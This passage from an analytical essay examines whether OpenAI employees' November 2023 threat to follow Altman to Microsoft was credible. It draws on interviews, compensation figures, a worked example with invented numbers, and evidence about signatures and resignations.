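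In December 2023 Business Insider interviewed current and former OpenAI employees and reported that most of the staff had not wanted to join Microsoft. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) both summarise the article. Neither summary gives the names or number of the interviewees, but they included at least one current and one former employee.

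The former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". According to DailyAI, this person was still in contact with current staff, which suggests the remark was partly second-hand. The current employee described Microsoft as "the biggest and slowest" of the major technology companies. DailyAI also quotes an employee saying, "We all left these big corporations to move fast and build exciting things."

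Money was the other objection. According to Sohail, base salaries at OpenAI usually started at $300,000, with equity worth $2 million over four years and much more for some people. For someone on that package, equity made up $500,000 of a yearly $800,000. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match compensation, but nothing bound it to do so. One employee, who presumably had not heard of Lightcap's $25 billion estimate, thought Microsoft was unlikely to pay for the equity people gave up by leaving.

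SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written while Altman still seemed set to join Microsoft, took the opposite view. It predicted that Microsoft would replace key employees' worthless PPUs with its own shares, in packages of more than $10 million for those who had spent several years at OpenAI. Even these employees would have had to earn the shares over several years, whereas the tender offer was due to pay out in December. An accountant or a new engineer also could not assume that Microsoft would consider them key employees.

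The interviews are weaker evidence because they took place after Altman had won. Employees still at OpenAI had little reason to tell a reporter that they had been keen to leave for Microsoft, and once the threat had worked, they could easily remember it as a bluff. DailyAI also reports, citing insiders, that employees were ready to carry out the threat but meant to look for jobs at other AI start-ups. If so, OpenAI would have lost them even though they were bluffing about Microsoft. Toner's testimony suggests, however, that the prospect of everyone moving to Microsoft together weighed more with her than scattered departures would have.

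### A threat nobody wants to carry out

An example with invented figures shows how an employee could dread going to Microsoft and still be ready to go. Suppose her equity will be worth $2 million if Altman returns, $0.4 million if he doesn't and the staff stay on under the old board, and nothing if most of the staff leave. She thinks Microsoft would pay her the full $2 million with probability *p*, and assumes she would otherwise get nothing for it.

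Leaving is then worth 2*p* million dollars to her on average, and staying is worth $0.4 million if her colleagues stay too. She does better by leaving when *p* is more than 0.2. At *p* = 0.25, she thinks Microsoft is three times as likely not to pay as to pay, but leaving is still worth $0.5 million on average.

Altman's return would give her $2 million for certain, which is better than leaving whenever *p* is below 1. She could therefore truthfully tell a reporter that she never wanted to work for Microsoft. But if the board refused to take Altman back, she would go, and a director who knew her figures would have to believe her threat to leave. With no offer from Microsoft or anyone else, *p* would be zero and she would stay, so the director could ignore her threat.

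Her choice also depends on what she expects her colleagues to do. If she is sure that most of them will leave, staying is worth nothing and even a small chance of compensation is better. If she thinks it equally likely that they will leave or stay, staying is worth $0.2 million on average, and she should leave when *p* is above 0.1. Departures could therefore spread like a bank run, in which depositors who would otherwise leave their money in the bank withdraw it because others might get there first. A commenter in *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, similarly argued that as more people signed the letter, PPUs lost value and signing became more attractive.

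The example leaves out salary and jobs at companies other than Microsoft. Loyalty to Altman would make someone willing to leave at a lower *p*. Dislike of Microsoft's culture would raise the *p* they needed, and so would caution, since many people would prefer a fairly safe $0.4 million to a one-in-four chance of $2 million. The example also treats *p* as fixed, but Microsoft would probably have paid more for a whole team than for people arriving one at a time. The staff needed to act together, and no individual could be sure that the others would.

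### Why the staff wanted Altman back

Employees had several reasons for signing, and these matter here because they point to different behaviour if the board had refused.

Those who were loyal to Altman would probably have followed him to Microsoft or anywhere else. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) describes how hundreds of employees posted the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" over the weekend. One researcher wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". Another employee, however, told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

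Others were angry with the board. In the letter, the staff complained that the directors had given no specific examples to support their allegations against Altman and had negotiated in bad faith. They said they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence". A LessWrong commenter who worked in finance and had no inside knowledge of OpenAI imagined the staff wondering how the board would treat them if this was how it treated the CEO.

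Someone who was mainly angry had good reason to leave but no particular reason to choose Microsoft. That person might also have accepted a new chief executive. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to look into the firing, and to keep talking to employees. Tammy Madsen, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told Abrams and Williams that these were laudable first steps. If the directors had held out for another week, Shear might have persuaded some of the signatories to stay.

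The tender offer gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back but a weaker one to leave. On Sunday 19 November, a day before the letter, Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) reported that investors were threatening to withdraw from the sale, which might give many employees an incentive to quit "or at least threaten to do so". It also reported that the buyers had not yet sent any money.

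Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and the author of *The Optimist* (2025), a book about Altman, also stresses the money. "The employees were looking at millions of dollars each," she said in a podcast interview, as quoted in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*. She said they thought their equity would be worthless if Altman left, and the recap explains that he was the one who handled relations with investors. (An AI system wrote the recap and a person edited it, so the wording may not be exact.)

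Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), as summarised on Pedro Doria's wiki, gives more weight to fear. In this account the staff were loyal to Altman, but they also feared that their technical work would fragment, that their equity would collapse, and that OpenAI could no longer pursue its mission without him. People who fear being left behind in a failing company watch what their colleagues do, so they would have stayed if most others had stayed, and left quickly if the researchers around them had started to go.

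Money and fear are probably the best explanation for why almost the whole company signed the letter, because they applied even to people who had no strong opinion of Altman or the board. Loyalty and anger are more likely reasons for the first resignations, since anyone who quit on Friday night gave up unvested equity and put the share sale at further risk before Microsoft had promised anything.

### Why the signatures do not show how many would have left

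An employee who intended to stay had almost as much reason to sign the letter as one who was about to leave, because both wanted Altman back and each signature made his return more likely. The letter was not legally binding, so 96 or 97 percent of employees could have signed it whether a tenth of the company or nearly all of it was prepared to leave.

Sohail reports that some employees also told Business Insider they had felt pressured to sign. The blog post *OpenAI #8* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later fired, has said under his own name that there was pressure and that he did not sign. He had fallen out with the company by then, but his account agrees with that of the anonymous employees, who had no public quarrel with OpenAI when they spoke.

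Employees may have felt pressure to sign. By the late counts, only between 23 and 32 people had not signed. One LessWrong commenter compared refusing to sign with putting your name on a short public list of people who dislike the boss, just as the boss may be about to return. Another suggested that managers tended to hold the most equity, so employees' own bosses may have urged them to sign. Both were guessing from outside the company, but their guesses are plausible. They also suggest that the first few hundred signatures are better evidence of employees' intentions than the last few hundred, because the early signatories could not be sure that the rest of the company would join them, while anyone who signed on Monday evening was joining a large majority.

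*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Hagey's book, says that before the letter, OpenAI's executives had already threatened to quit en masse unless the board explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors did not resign, and Murati and Lightcap were both still at OpenAI on Monday. A director could reasonably have wondered whether the letter was another threat that would not be carried out.

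### Who was ready to leave

Friday's resignations are the strongest evidence that any of the staff were serious about leaving. *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* (Victor and Efrati) reports that three senior researchers, including Pachocki, resigned in addition to Brockman. But these employees were unusual in that they could expect to find work or funding almost anywhere.

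Scott's email about the "whole horde" of employees is evidence about a larger group. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces its opening lines, which show that he sent it at 7:31 on Sunday morning to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, with Nadella and Smith among the other recipients. He was helping Shaw with a timeline of events. GeekWire quotes him describing the employees as "expressing loyalty" to Altman and Brockman as well as threatening to resign.

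Scott had no obvious reason to exaggerate in a private email to colleagues. But he probably got his information from Altman and Brockman, who were negotiating with the board and would have wanted Microsoft to think the staff were behind them. It is also easy to send a message of support to a popular boss who has just lost his job, even without having thought hard about resigning.

The evidence from Sunday night is harder to dismiss. After Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return, dozens of them announced internally that they were quitting, a person with knowledge of the situation told The Information. The site first reported this before Nadella's midnight announcement and added the Microsoft news in an update. Some staff had said they would be interested in joining a new company if Altman started one, and Google and other rivals had been trying to recruit them for two days. The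 employees who said they were quitting believed the board's decision was final.

Most of them had evidently not completed their resignations by Monday, since nearly all the staff were still there to sign the letter. "Dozens" may also have been less than a tenth of the company. Still, this was the closest the threat came to being tested, and it suggests that a substantial group would have left even without an offer from Microsoft.

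Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because employees were planning to quit en masse, Luciano-Adams reports. He had reason to say this, since Musk was suing Microsoft, but the order of events supports him. According to DailyAI, people inside Microsoft saw hiring everyone as a last resort, so neither Microsoft nor the staff much wanted the move they were preparing for.

If the board had refused on Tuesday, many of the researchers would probably have left within days, some to join Altman at Microsoft and others for Google or start-ups. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara, expected a larger departure, telling Abrams and Williams that most of the signatories would probably follow Altman if the board did not act carefully. For employees with fewer job options, the decision would have depended heavily on whether Microsoft put its promise about equity in writing before Shear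 could persuade their colleagues to stay.
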